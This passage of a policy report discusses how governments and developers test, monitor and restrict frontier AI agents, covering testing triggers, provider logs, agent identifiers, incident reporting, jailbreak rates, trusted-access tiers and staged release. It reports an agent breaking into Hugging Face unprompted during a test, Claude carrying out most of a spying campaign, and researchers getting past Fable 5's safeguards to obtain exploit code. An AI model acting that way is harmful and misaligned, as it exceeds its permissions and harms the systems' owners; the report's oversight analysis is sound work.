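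Somebody has to test a model to find out whether it needs testing, and the answer depends partly on how much effort goes into trying to elicit its abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members all publish policies on advanced cyber threats, concedes that companies find it hard to set and evaluate thresholds. Companies also have to consider how much the same abilities would help defenders.

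| Trigger | When testers can apply it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Before or during training | Misses efficiently trained models and new scaffolds |
| Perplexity | During training | Misses much of what makes models capable; easy to game |
| Measured capability | After at least a short test | Depends on elicitation; tests become saturated |
| Change in a scaffold | When its users or its test scores pass a set level | Few reliable counts of users |

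These triggers work better together. A testing body could use training computation to decide which developers must notify it, then give each new model a short standard test and reserve full evaluations for models that do well or have unclear results. It could also repeat the short test on an existing model whenever a new scaffold becomes popular, since no developer would have a reason to notify it then.

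### Who has to test now

No federal rule in the United States requires developers to let the government test their models. Before May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as it was then called, had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It added Google, Microsoft and xAI that month, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says these voluntary tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

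The June order added a second voluntary route. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that the government can get access to covered models up to 30 days before wider release. eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* notes that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) observes that the order creates substantial government machinery, although companies can decline to take part. Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, reports that the White House reviewed the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August.

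Thirty days would be more than seven times as long as AISI spent on GPT-6.2 Astra, so the order could remove one of the main limits on testers if companies grant the full period. But the public may never learn which models the government tested or how those models performed. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) also notes that the order gives no specifics on safety testing.

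In late September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord itself had no deadlines, but the White House and the companies agreed on some in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

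| What each company has agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical controls | December 2026 |
| Put minimum standards for those controls into force | January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and check compliance | January 2027 |

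The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls are partly meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A company can meet the December audit deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor, because the commitments set no date for finishing an audit.

The accord also leaves out several developers whose models people can download. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed it, and neither have the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai. Officials therefore can't rely on these audits to learn what the public will be able to do. Anyone can test an open-weight model after its release without the developer's permission, but by then no one can recall it.

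The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce serious risks. The law presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers do most of the testing, though the European Commission can carry out evaluations too. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties are separate from the ones for general-purpose models.

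### Remedies and their costs

Some evaluators want to start testing while a model is still in training. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that a clever model with bad goals could do harm before its public release, during training or internal tests. Axios reports that during a safety test, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, without a person directing them.

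Earlier tests would also give evaluators more than a few days. But the developer would have to share unfinished models, which increases the risk of leaks, and the testers would have to recheck their results at the end. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts when AISI tested it, compared with three for the earlier version. Chance could explain that difference. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

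Retesting products after release takes less negotiation, because a testing body can buy access like any other customer. It can also find out what the safeguards stop in practice. Developers change their products after release, as Anthropic did when it returned Fable 5 to sale with a stricter cybersecurity screen. But a tester who uses the public product can't switch the safeguards off, so a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task, and finding that out still requires pre-release access.

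A small sample of scaffolds could cover much of actual use. A testing body could take the three most popular scaffolds and the two that score highest, and run each with the four strongest models at two budgets. That makes 40 combinations, or 400 runs with ten attempts at each. At $168 a run, one round would cost about $67,000 in computing, so the body could afford to repeat it every few months. The popular scaffolds are better for forecasting what typical users can do, while the high-scoring ones matter more for misuse, because a determined attacker may use a program few others have heard of.

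Other organisations could test many more combinations if they had the tools. AISI already gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations. If it also published its best tasks, developers could train on them and attackers could practise on a realistic range. Amin Karbasi, an AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that when every model scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. A reasonable compromise is to publish the software and the saturated tasks but keep the current tasks secret.

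Independent auditors can examine internal records to check things a capability test doesn't cover, such as whether staff respond to safety alarms. But Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the White House accord doesn't specify who may audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore keep its promise under the accord even if it hired a firm to assess controls that the firm had helped design, or limited the audit so narrowly that it excluded the main risks.

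Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited audits and would probably gain business from stricter requirements, but the gap is real. A government could narrow it by requiring auditors to publish what they examined, what they left out and what other work they do for the developer. Auditors would still have a reason to be lenient because the developer pays them, so a public body should check a sample of audits.

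Desai also describes a new service that combines a standard security audit with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. Even quarterly testing may be too slow. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, agents will be able to do tasks almost 1.8 times as long by the next test.

Public reports face the same problem. The first *International AI Safety Report*, backed by 30 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD, came out in January 2025. Within the year, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25%. Bengio and colleagues decided that a single annual report could not keep up and began to publish shorter updates between editions. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 74.2% with tools. Short updates leave experts less time to reach agreement, so the annual report is still the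 better place for conclusions that change slowly. A testing body could likewise publish a dated note for each new result and review its methods yearly.

### The case for a strong central body

Central testing is still worth funding despite the number of untested combinations. An official could spend the money on watching what users do instead, but that can reveal a dangerous ability only after someone has used it. AISI found out what GPT-6.2 Astra could do before OpenAI released it, and probably months before people will be able to download a model that can do the same. After the result, the National Cyber Security Centre warned all organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Organisations could more easily have dismissed the warning as marketing if it had been based only on OpenAI's own tests.

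Private evaluators can't fully replace such a body, partly because someone has to check the evaluators. They also depend on the developers for access and often for income, and most can't use classified information. If each developer chose its own auditor and tests, nobody could say which company's model was more dangerous.

OpenAI has proposed strengthening CAISI. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the same proposal would put several state AI laws into federal law and then prevent states from making their own. A large developer may well prefer one national regulator to 50 state ones, so its support is probably partly self-interested. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the government must rebuild its own expertise. Without experienced staff, a testing body would have to accept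 a developer's explanation for a strange result, even when the real cause was a mistake in the test.

If one body does all the testing, it can repeat the same blind spot in every evaluation, and a government that wants its national companies to succeed may prefer not to publish bad news. Outside evaluators with access to the same models would reduce both risks. The central body should therefore concentrate on a few difficult tests in fields where a single success matters, such as hacking and biological weapons, and help others test the rest. To do this well, it needs several weeks with each important model, enough computing power for hundreds of runs, and the right to publish its conclusions without the developer's approval.

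Its reports should record the test conditions in full and give a date by which the testers expect to repeat each test. When a model fails at hacking, a limit of four months before retesting would be reasonable, because OpenAI's models went from failing Zero Energy to solving it every time in about four months. A finding that a model succeeded needs no such limit, though the reported cost and speed will soon be out of date.

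## Monitoring agents after release

Tests before release can't account for what people later do with a model. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls for more information about who uses agents, and where, how and why they use them.

A forecasting unit needs to find out which agents people use, what they use them for, what harm results and whether the forecast still holds. The companies that host models can see the most, but only for agents that use their services. Website operators, victims and researchers see less of each agent, but they may come across agents of any kind.

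### Provider logs and threat reports

An agent sends its model a request at every step, so the company hosting the model receives a fairly complete record of the agent's work, including the user's instructions, the pages the agent has read and the commands it is about to run. The company can link this record to an account. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) covers 30 leading agent products, nearly all of which relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Three companies therefore hold records on most of the best-known agents.

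Outsiders see only what these companies choose to publish, mostly in threat reports about misuse. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper from the think tank Carnegie Europe (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), reports that Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work without human guidance. Google and OpenAI have also reported misuse by state-linked groups.

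Companies' reports of misuse show how much of a real operation an attacker could hand over to an agent, which a benchmark can't. They are a poor guide to how common misuse is, because a company that gets better at detecting it will report more cases even if the true number stays the same. Each company also sees only its own part of an operation. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) mentions a lone attacker who used both Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. Neither company's logs would have included the attacker's calls to the other company's model.

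Automated monitoring also produces false alarms. Suppose a company's customers run 100 million agent sessions a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will flag about 100,900 sessions. Fewer than one in a hundred of those will be harmful, so staff who review them will mostly read innocent people's emails and files.

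Companies can protect privacy by screening requests as they arrive and not storing them. Chan and colleagues note that some cloud companies already offered this to business customers, although Google still kept logs for 72 hours. But an investigator who hears of an incident a month later may find no record of it.

A forecaster rarely needs individual records, so the unit could ask each company for consistently defined weekly totals, such as the number of accounts it suspended for hacking. Chan and colleagues suggest that investigators should have to show a compelling need, and perhaps get a third party's approval, before they receive records that identify a user.

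### Agent identifiers and activity records

A website that receives an order often can't tell whether a person or an agent placed it. Chan and colleagues propose agent identifiers, which are labels attached to some of an agent's outputs. An identifier could be a watermark on an image, or a line of text in the part of a website request that the user doesn't see. It may show only that an agent was involved, or it may point to an "agent card" that lists the developer, the user, and the agent's tools and permissions. If a bank's customers complained about an agent running a scam, a regulator could look up the agent's card and ask the company that operates the agent to shut it down.

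*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a later paper by Chan and other co-authors, adds identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company that can be held responsible for it. The paper compares this to a car's number plate. A website could see the identifier, but only authorised bodies could look up the owner. An identifier could also link an agent to any sub-agents it creates, so that investigators don't mistake one operation for many.

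The same paper proposed separate channels for agent traffic. A payment service could then count agent transactions, or close the agent channel during an attack without locking out its human customers. This works only if agents use the channel, and the paper warned that they might soon handle ordinary websites well enough to have little reason to switch.

By the end of 2025, few products had adopted ways for people and websites to identify their agents. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that an agent is an AI for 21 of the 30 products. Seven published stable names and internet addresses that websites could use to recognise their agents, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. Websites can check its signature against a key that OpenAI publishes, which makes it harder to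 fake than a name that any program can copy.

Some companies have commercial reasons not to identify their agents. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser agent, argues that an assistant fetching a page for its user works "just like a human assistant" and need not follow websites' instructions for automated visitors. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself. As long as such disputes continue, a website's count of declared agents will give only the minimum number of agents visiting it.

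Identifiers can also endanger the people they describe. An attacker who obtained records of an agent's activity could learn which services its owner uses and plant malicious instructions there. Chan and colleagues therefore want the amount of information collected to depend on the risk. They point to American commodities regulators, who collect identifying details only from traders above a certain size.

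Activity records are logs of what an agent received and did. The company that operates the agent and each website or payment service the agent uses may keep their own. Investigators often struggle to match these records. When OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack but couldn't tell from the traffic who was responsible. OpenAI had separately noticed something wrong in one of its tests. According to Chocron and colleagues, the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

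Chocron and colleagues propose a way to make that connection quickly. An authorised body places a distinctive phrase, such as an invented reference code, where the agent will read it. The agent passes the phrase to its model, and the body asks the model's provider to search its logs for that phrase within a narrow time window. A match identifies the account. In their tests, this worked almost perfectly when the agent's operator wasn't trying to avoid detection. The provider must have kept its logs, and the search also covers other customers' records. Chocron and colleagues therefore assume that the provider accepts only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis and records each one for audit.

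### Real-time monitoring in Europe

Logs help investigators after an incident, but an organisation that uses agents may want to stop one before it does harm. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that the EU's rules focus too much on developers and on approving products before sale. They want organisations that deploy agents to monitor them as they work, limit what they can do and log their actions. They also want someone to be able to suspend an agent whose behaviour changes. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would lead shared channels for reporting unusual behaviour, together with national response teams and industry groups. Without such channels, officials would struggle to tell an isolated fault from the start of a wider attack.

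Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* similarly criticises the Act for having organisations assess effects on fundamental rights periodically, when agents need continuous monitoring. It also argues that people may not always be able to halt or reverse what an agent does when it places orders faster than anyone can follow.

The main obstacle is practical. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) observe in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that major regulators and developers now agree that real-time monitoring is needed, but that no mature system exists for the number and complexity of agents in use. A legal duty to monitor would probably be hardest on hospitals and small utilities, which Csernatoni and Pawlak themselves consider the most vulnerable and the least well equipped. The EU could start with agents that can move money or change critical systems,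 and pay for shared monitoring services for organisations that can't run their own.

### Incident reports

Some harms would not look like misuse in a provider's log. In February 2026, Microsoft confirmed that a bug had caused its 365 Copilot Chat to summarise confidential emails for weeks, despite settings meant to prevent this. The program was working inside systems it had permission to use. Officials will usually learn of such failures only if the company or its customers report them.

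Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow enough that a loss of control, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer can also count if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. An agent that broke into another company's network without hurting anyone could fall outside the law. The state will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027, which is too slow for a forecast that the unit may need to revise within days.

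The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Both depend on what the developer knows, and a developer that publishes its model's parameters may never learn what people did with them.

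Britain's minister for AI told Parliament on 12 October that the government was developing plans for responding when agents cause serious harm, including by acting beyond their instructions (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The government is also considering whether its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services, should provide for near-miss reporting. Such reports would be especially useful to forecasters because near misses are more common than disasters. If one failure in 20 causes harm, a unit that hears only about harmful failures will miss an average of 19 others before it learns of one.

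Some incidents will cross borders. Axios reported in September that the United States had announced a channel with China for AI incidents ("U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions"). Such a channel might help one government find out whether the other had intended an attack, but a forecasting unit can't count on seeing what the governments share through it.

Companies may hesitate to report incidents because they fear for their reputations. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests confidential reporting like that used in aviation, and proposes that agents could report what other agents do. Automated reporting would cover far more interactions, but attackers could flood the system with false reports. Reports can also expose victims' private data, so a forecasting unit should receive the date, type of agent, method and severity, but no names.

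### Registries of agent products

A registry lists the agents on the market and what is publicly known about them. Staufer and colleagues built the leading example from public documents and correspondence with developers. They began with 95 candidates and kept 30 that worked with little supervision, needed no programming to set up, and were either widely used or made by major developers. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each one.

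The team found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. Developers had published no internal safety results for 25 of the products, so forecasters can't use any that exist. The team found information about outside testing for only three products, and only four had safety documents that covered the agent itself as well as the underlying model. Twelve products offered customers no way to monitor usage, or only a notice when they reached a limit. A blank entry doesn't prove that a developer did no testing, since the team relied on public information and only four of the 30 developers gave substantive comments.

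A registry poses almost no risk to privacy because it describes products, not people, but it is slow to update. Staufer and colleagues stopped collecting data on 31 December 2025, about a month before OpenClaw became famous. A government unit could update a shorter list every week, recording each agent's default model, tools, permissions and latest major change. The unit could use this list to decide what to test, but it would still need other sources to find out how many people use each product.

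### Sampling public networks

Researchers can look for agents on the internet without any company's help. They can scan for exposed installations, as Censys did with OpenClaw, or ask a fixed group of websites to count visits from agents. They can also set up honeypots, decoy computers that no legitimate visitor has a reason to enter. An intruder that acts faster than a person could and adapts to what it finds may be an agent, although an ordinary script can look similar.

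The unit can estimate how many agents its websites miss by sending known agents to them. If the sites detect eight of 20 common agents, the unit could multiply their counts by 2.5. It should weight the agents by popularity, because missing one widely used agent matters more than missing several obscure ones. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) notes that researchers have protected privacy by studying agents with test tasks of this kind. Counting real visitors is more intrusive because internet addresses can identify people, so the websites should send the unit only totals.

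Public samples share the weaknesses of the OpenClaw and Moltbook counts, since they miss private agents and can mistake accounts for people.

### Agents that leave no provider log

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* acknowledges that no intermediary can monitor an agent that runs entirely on its user's computer. But even some state-backed attackers use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can log their requests. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe how a tool used by the Russian group APT28 sent its requests to an open model through Hugging Face.

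| Who may have a record | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Company that hosts the open-weight model | Requests, answers and the customer's account | Models on customers' own machines |
| Company that rents out servers | Amount of computing, times and payment details | Usually, what the agent is doing |
| Payment service | Purchases, transfers and linked accounts | Work that involves no payment, and whether an agent or a person paid |
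| Website or online tool | The agent's visits and commands | The model and its owner, unless the agent identifies itself |
| Victim | Damage, messages and traces on the attacked system | Failed attempts that nobody noticed |

Chan and colleagues suggest using some of these companies to extend monitoring to agents without a provider. A company that rents out servers could ask customers with very large deployments to prove that they keep records. A bank could refuse high-risk transactions from agents that lack an identifier. Neither measure would cover a small agent that runs on a home computer and avoids such services.

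These measures could also give a few companies a great deal of power. Because a few companies dominate cloud computing, Chan and colleagues liken monitoring all their customers to monitoring much of society. If every useful website accepted only agents from approved companies, people would have to use those companies' products even if the companies kept intrusive logs. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary standards and requiring identifiers only for high-risk services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens. Checks on customers' identities raise similar problems.

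For a locally run agent, the best evidence often comes from the victim. Investigators may find the scaffold's files on a compromised machine, or a command history showing commands entered faster than a person could type. They often can't tell which model the agent used. The unit should record such cases as "model unknown", because leaving them out would make downloaded models look safer than they are.

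### Indicators for revising a forecast within a week

If a unit decides in advance what evidence would change its assessment, it can act on that evidence when it arrives without first arguing about whether it matters. The thresholds below are examples, and a real unit should adjust them after collecting a few months of data.

| Indicator | Source | Threshold | What to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with a downloaded model | Victims and response teams | One confirmed case of a task the unit thought open-weight models could not yet do | Access lag |
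| Misuse by a novice | Provider threat reports | One confirmed case of a task that previously needed an expert | What the most capable users can do |
| Harmful incidents involving agents | National incident reports | Ten separate incidents in a week, when four is normal | Rate of misuse |
| Use of a new open-weight model | Hosting companies | 20% of all tokens they process for open-weight models within two weeks of release | Uptake |
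| Agent visits | Fixed group of websites | Twice the average of the previous four weeks | Uptake |
| New scaffold | Product registry, followed by a short test | 50% more tasks solved than with the best earlier scaffold and the same model | Today's starting capability |

The threshold for incidents has to allow for chance. If incidents occur independently at an average of four a week, ten or more will occur in about 0.8% of weeks, or once in a little over two years. If the true rate doubled to eight, the chance of reaching ten in any given week would be 28%, and if it tripled, 76%. A threshold of eight would have a 55% chance of catching a doubling in any given week, but would cause a false alarm about every 20 weeks. The unit could therefore start checking at eight incidents and revise at ten. It should count an attack on 50 companies by one agent as one incident, since the reports aren't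 independent.

Suppose that on Monday 1 February 2027, a response team tells the unit that an agent running on a downloaded model has taken over a well-defended company network. The unit had expected open-weight models to match OpenAI's success on Zero Energy between April and July. It had given a 10% chance that one could already do so. It judges that it would receive such a report with 60% probability if the capability existed, and with 3% probability if it didn't, perhaps because investigators had overlooked a human operator. The new probability is

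(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.03) ≈ 69%

On Tuesday, the unit asks for the evidence that the agent worked alone, and testers start running the same model and scaffold on the range. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, so the testers could have several results by Friday even if the open-weight model is slower. If the open-weight model succeeds, its lag on this task is at most two months, counted from AISI's December report, instead of four to seven. With a doubling time of 5.7 months, cutting the lag from four months to two raises the open-weight hacking horizon projected for a year from now from 2.6 to 3.4 times today's frontier.

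If the model fails every run, the unit shouldn't return to its old forecast, because the attacker may have used a better scaffold or made more attempts. It could keep four to seven months as its main estimate, extend the lower end of the range down to two months, and set a date for another test. It should also record whether the original report proved correct, so that it can replace the assumed 60% and 3% with measured rates.

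## Choosing access controls

A developer or government that learns of a dangerous ability has to decide who may use it. The options range from filters, which a company can change overnight, to laws against publishing a model's weights. Most of these controls restrict one company's product or one country's companies, so they keep an ability from the public only until someone they don't cover releases a model with the same ability. The access lag therefore limits how much time the controls can gain.

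### Filters and identity checks

The lightest control is a list of forbidden uses. By itself it stops only people who care about losing their account, so developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and add classifiers that block whatever looks dangerous.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which inconveniences honest customers but lets fewer harmful requests through. For Fable 5, Anthropic made this "safety margin" much larger than in any earlier launch. When it tightened the classifiers again in the summer, the model lost about ten points on Mercor's software engineering benchmark.

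Users can sometimes get past the filters with a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks the model or its classifiers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in jailbreak tests on hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, 20 attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. The real chance is probably lower, because OpenAI also uses separate classifiers and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Filters stop casual misuse and make determined attackers spend time and money, but the delay ends when a good jailbreak spreads or a comparable model without filters appears.

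A filter can also apply to every customer. Martin reports that on 8 December, Anthropic said it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption. That presumably includes cryptographers who look for weaknesses to fix.

Identity checks make it harder for a banned customer to return under a new email address, and they discourage attackers who fear the police could trace them. They don't stop someone using a stolen identity. Developers usually ask for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, which excludes people who lack documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous. The checks can also go wrong. OpenAI removed some individuals' access to its security programme because of a fault in its verification process, and asked them to apply again.

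### Trusted access for security professionals

The same request can come from a criminal or from a company testing its own defences, so a filter that checks only the request will often block the company or allow the criminal. Trusted access lets a developer relax its filters for people whose work it has checked. OpenAI began its programme in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*). In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's fairly open system of tiers with Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations. TechSpot's figure of 150 may include organisations added later.

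Both companies now use tiers. The table combines Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* with the rules that OpenAI publishes for its programme, Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations with paid plans | Photo ID or business registration; description of the work; secure login | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real |
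| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Evidence of professional testing; background checks; company-controlled devices | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | In-depth review together with the US government | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | For individuals: ID, a paid plan and a physical security key | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models |
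| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses | Review of the organisation and its intended use | Fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra; a specialist model, GPT-5.6 Cyber |

The higher tiers allow far more than the lower ones. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's models answered requests for advanced security work, such as chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them with its ordinary settings and 2% with Daybreak Blue settings, while GPT-5.6 Cyber answered 95%. For this kind of work, a forecaster should therefore group people with Blue approval with ordinary users and treat those with Red approval separately.

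Established firms can prove themselves easily. A security testing company can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access with, for example, a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without such a credential must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, describe its services publicly, and supply a client reference or a redacted contract or report from the past 12 months. A skilled tester whose business is less than a year old can't qualify that way. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, but Red Team decisions are taking longer because of demand.

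These checks keep out attackers with no professional record. They are weaker against dishonest employees and stolen accounts, which is presumably why both companies require secure logins and limit who can use the unlocked models. If 1,000 organisations each enrolled 75 people, and one person in 10,000 misused the access or lost control of an account each year, there would be seven or eight cases a year.

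Approved users still meet some refusals, Anthropic normally keeps their data to check for misuse, and a firm needs separate approval to use Claude on its clients' systems. According to an October version of the *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic also considers the laws of the place where an applicant operates, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion. A private company therefore strongly influences which security firms can compete with the best tools.

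A developer can reach more defenders by giving them only the results of a model's work. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that its Claude Security product would scan customers' code with Mythos 5. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but can't ask the model to write an attack. This is safer than direct access, but a dishonest customer might still upload an open-source program that other people rely on and receive a list of its flaws.

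### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer first gives a model to a small group, then adds others as it learns how people use the model and improves the safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections. It launched the model on 3 September for a limited set of Daybreak organisations, with paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

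OpenAI released Astra's full hacking ability more slowly, giving it first to a small group of testers and saying that Daybreak Blue users would get it later. In late November, Blue users still had Astra with its standard safeguards unless their organisation also had Red approval. A staged release can leave later groups waiting indefinitely if the developer doesn't commit to dates.

Anthropic widened access to its Mythos models over six months. From 4 November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. A group's head start over the public was therefore the time between its first access to a Mythos model and that date.

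| Group | First access to a Mythos model | Head start |
|---|---|---|
| Selected organisations | 7 April | 211 days |
| Large customers, through Claude Security scans | 21 August | 75 days |
| Verified professionals, including individuals | About 6 October | 29 days |

The release order gave a few organisations a head start of seven months and independent researchers one of about four weeks. Anthropic already offered the researchers weaker Claude models with reduced safeguards before October, but most defenders still waited nearly as long as the attackers did. A developer that expects an open-weight rival in the autumn should schedule its later release stages around that date, because each month of delay shortens the head start of the last defenders to get access by a month.

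### Removing dangerous training material

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't check identities or run filters on other people's computers. It can train the model to refuse, but AISI notes that people with the weights can often easily undo this training. The remaining option is to leave some of the ability out of the model.

Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The published model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which had scored 33%.

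The removal undid about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. The two models came out 99 days apart, so if the score had risen evenly, 9.5 points would equal about 16 days of progress. Points are harder to gain near 100%, and adjusting for this gives about 27 days. The removal therefore set the model back by perhaps two to four weeks on this test.

An attacker could easily recover that loss by trying again. A model that succeeds 81% of the time would succeed at least once in two independent attempts about 96% of the time. The real gain is usually smaller, but Moonshot's measure would still mostly hinder people who can't try again or can't tell that the first attempt failed.

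Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3 on the same base, so Moonshot presumably removed material only from the later stages of training. Filtering the original data might prevent a model from learning the skill at all, but the developer would have to pay for a new base model. Anyone with the weights and suitable examples could also try to train the skill back in.

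AISI's later tests don't show whether the removal worked, because they didn't cover exploit development, the skill that Maier says Moonshot set out to reduce. Outsiders also can't compare the published model with the version that scored 90.5% unless Moonshot shares that version. Reducing this skill also hinders defenders, who write exploits to check whether a flaw is serious.

### Licensing and the power to block

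Under a licensing law, a developer needs the government's permission to train, sell or export certain models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes a similar rule for the United States. Every model, American or Chinese, open or closed, could be sold there only after passing tests for risks related to hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control.

Such a law would stop companies from selling a model that failed, but a criminal could still download one from a foreign website. Legitimate users would have to wait for the review before getting each new model. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a 30-day review would leave them with agents whose horizon is about 17% shorter at any given time, unless developers submitted their models earlier.

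Blocking powers apply to particular models. The US government used one in June, separately from the 2 June executive order that set up voluntary testing. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived on 12 June and used export controls to bar every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. A company that already verified its customers could have obeyed the same order with less disruption.

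The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models on the same problems. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

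On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models, which had been in place for 18 days (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026)). Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Stanciuc adds that the company agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government.

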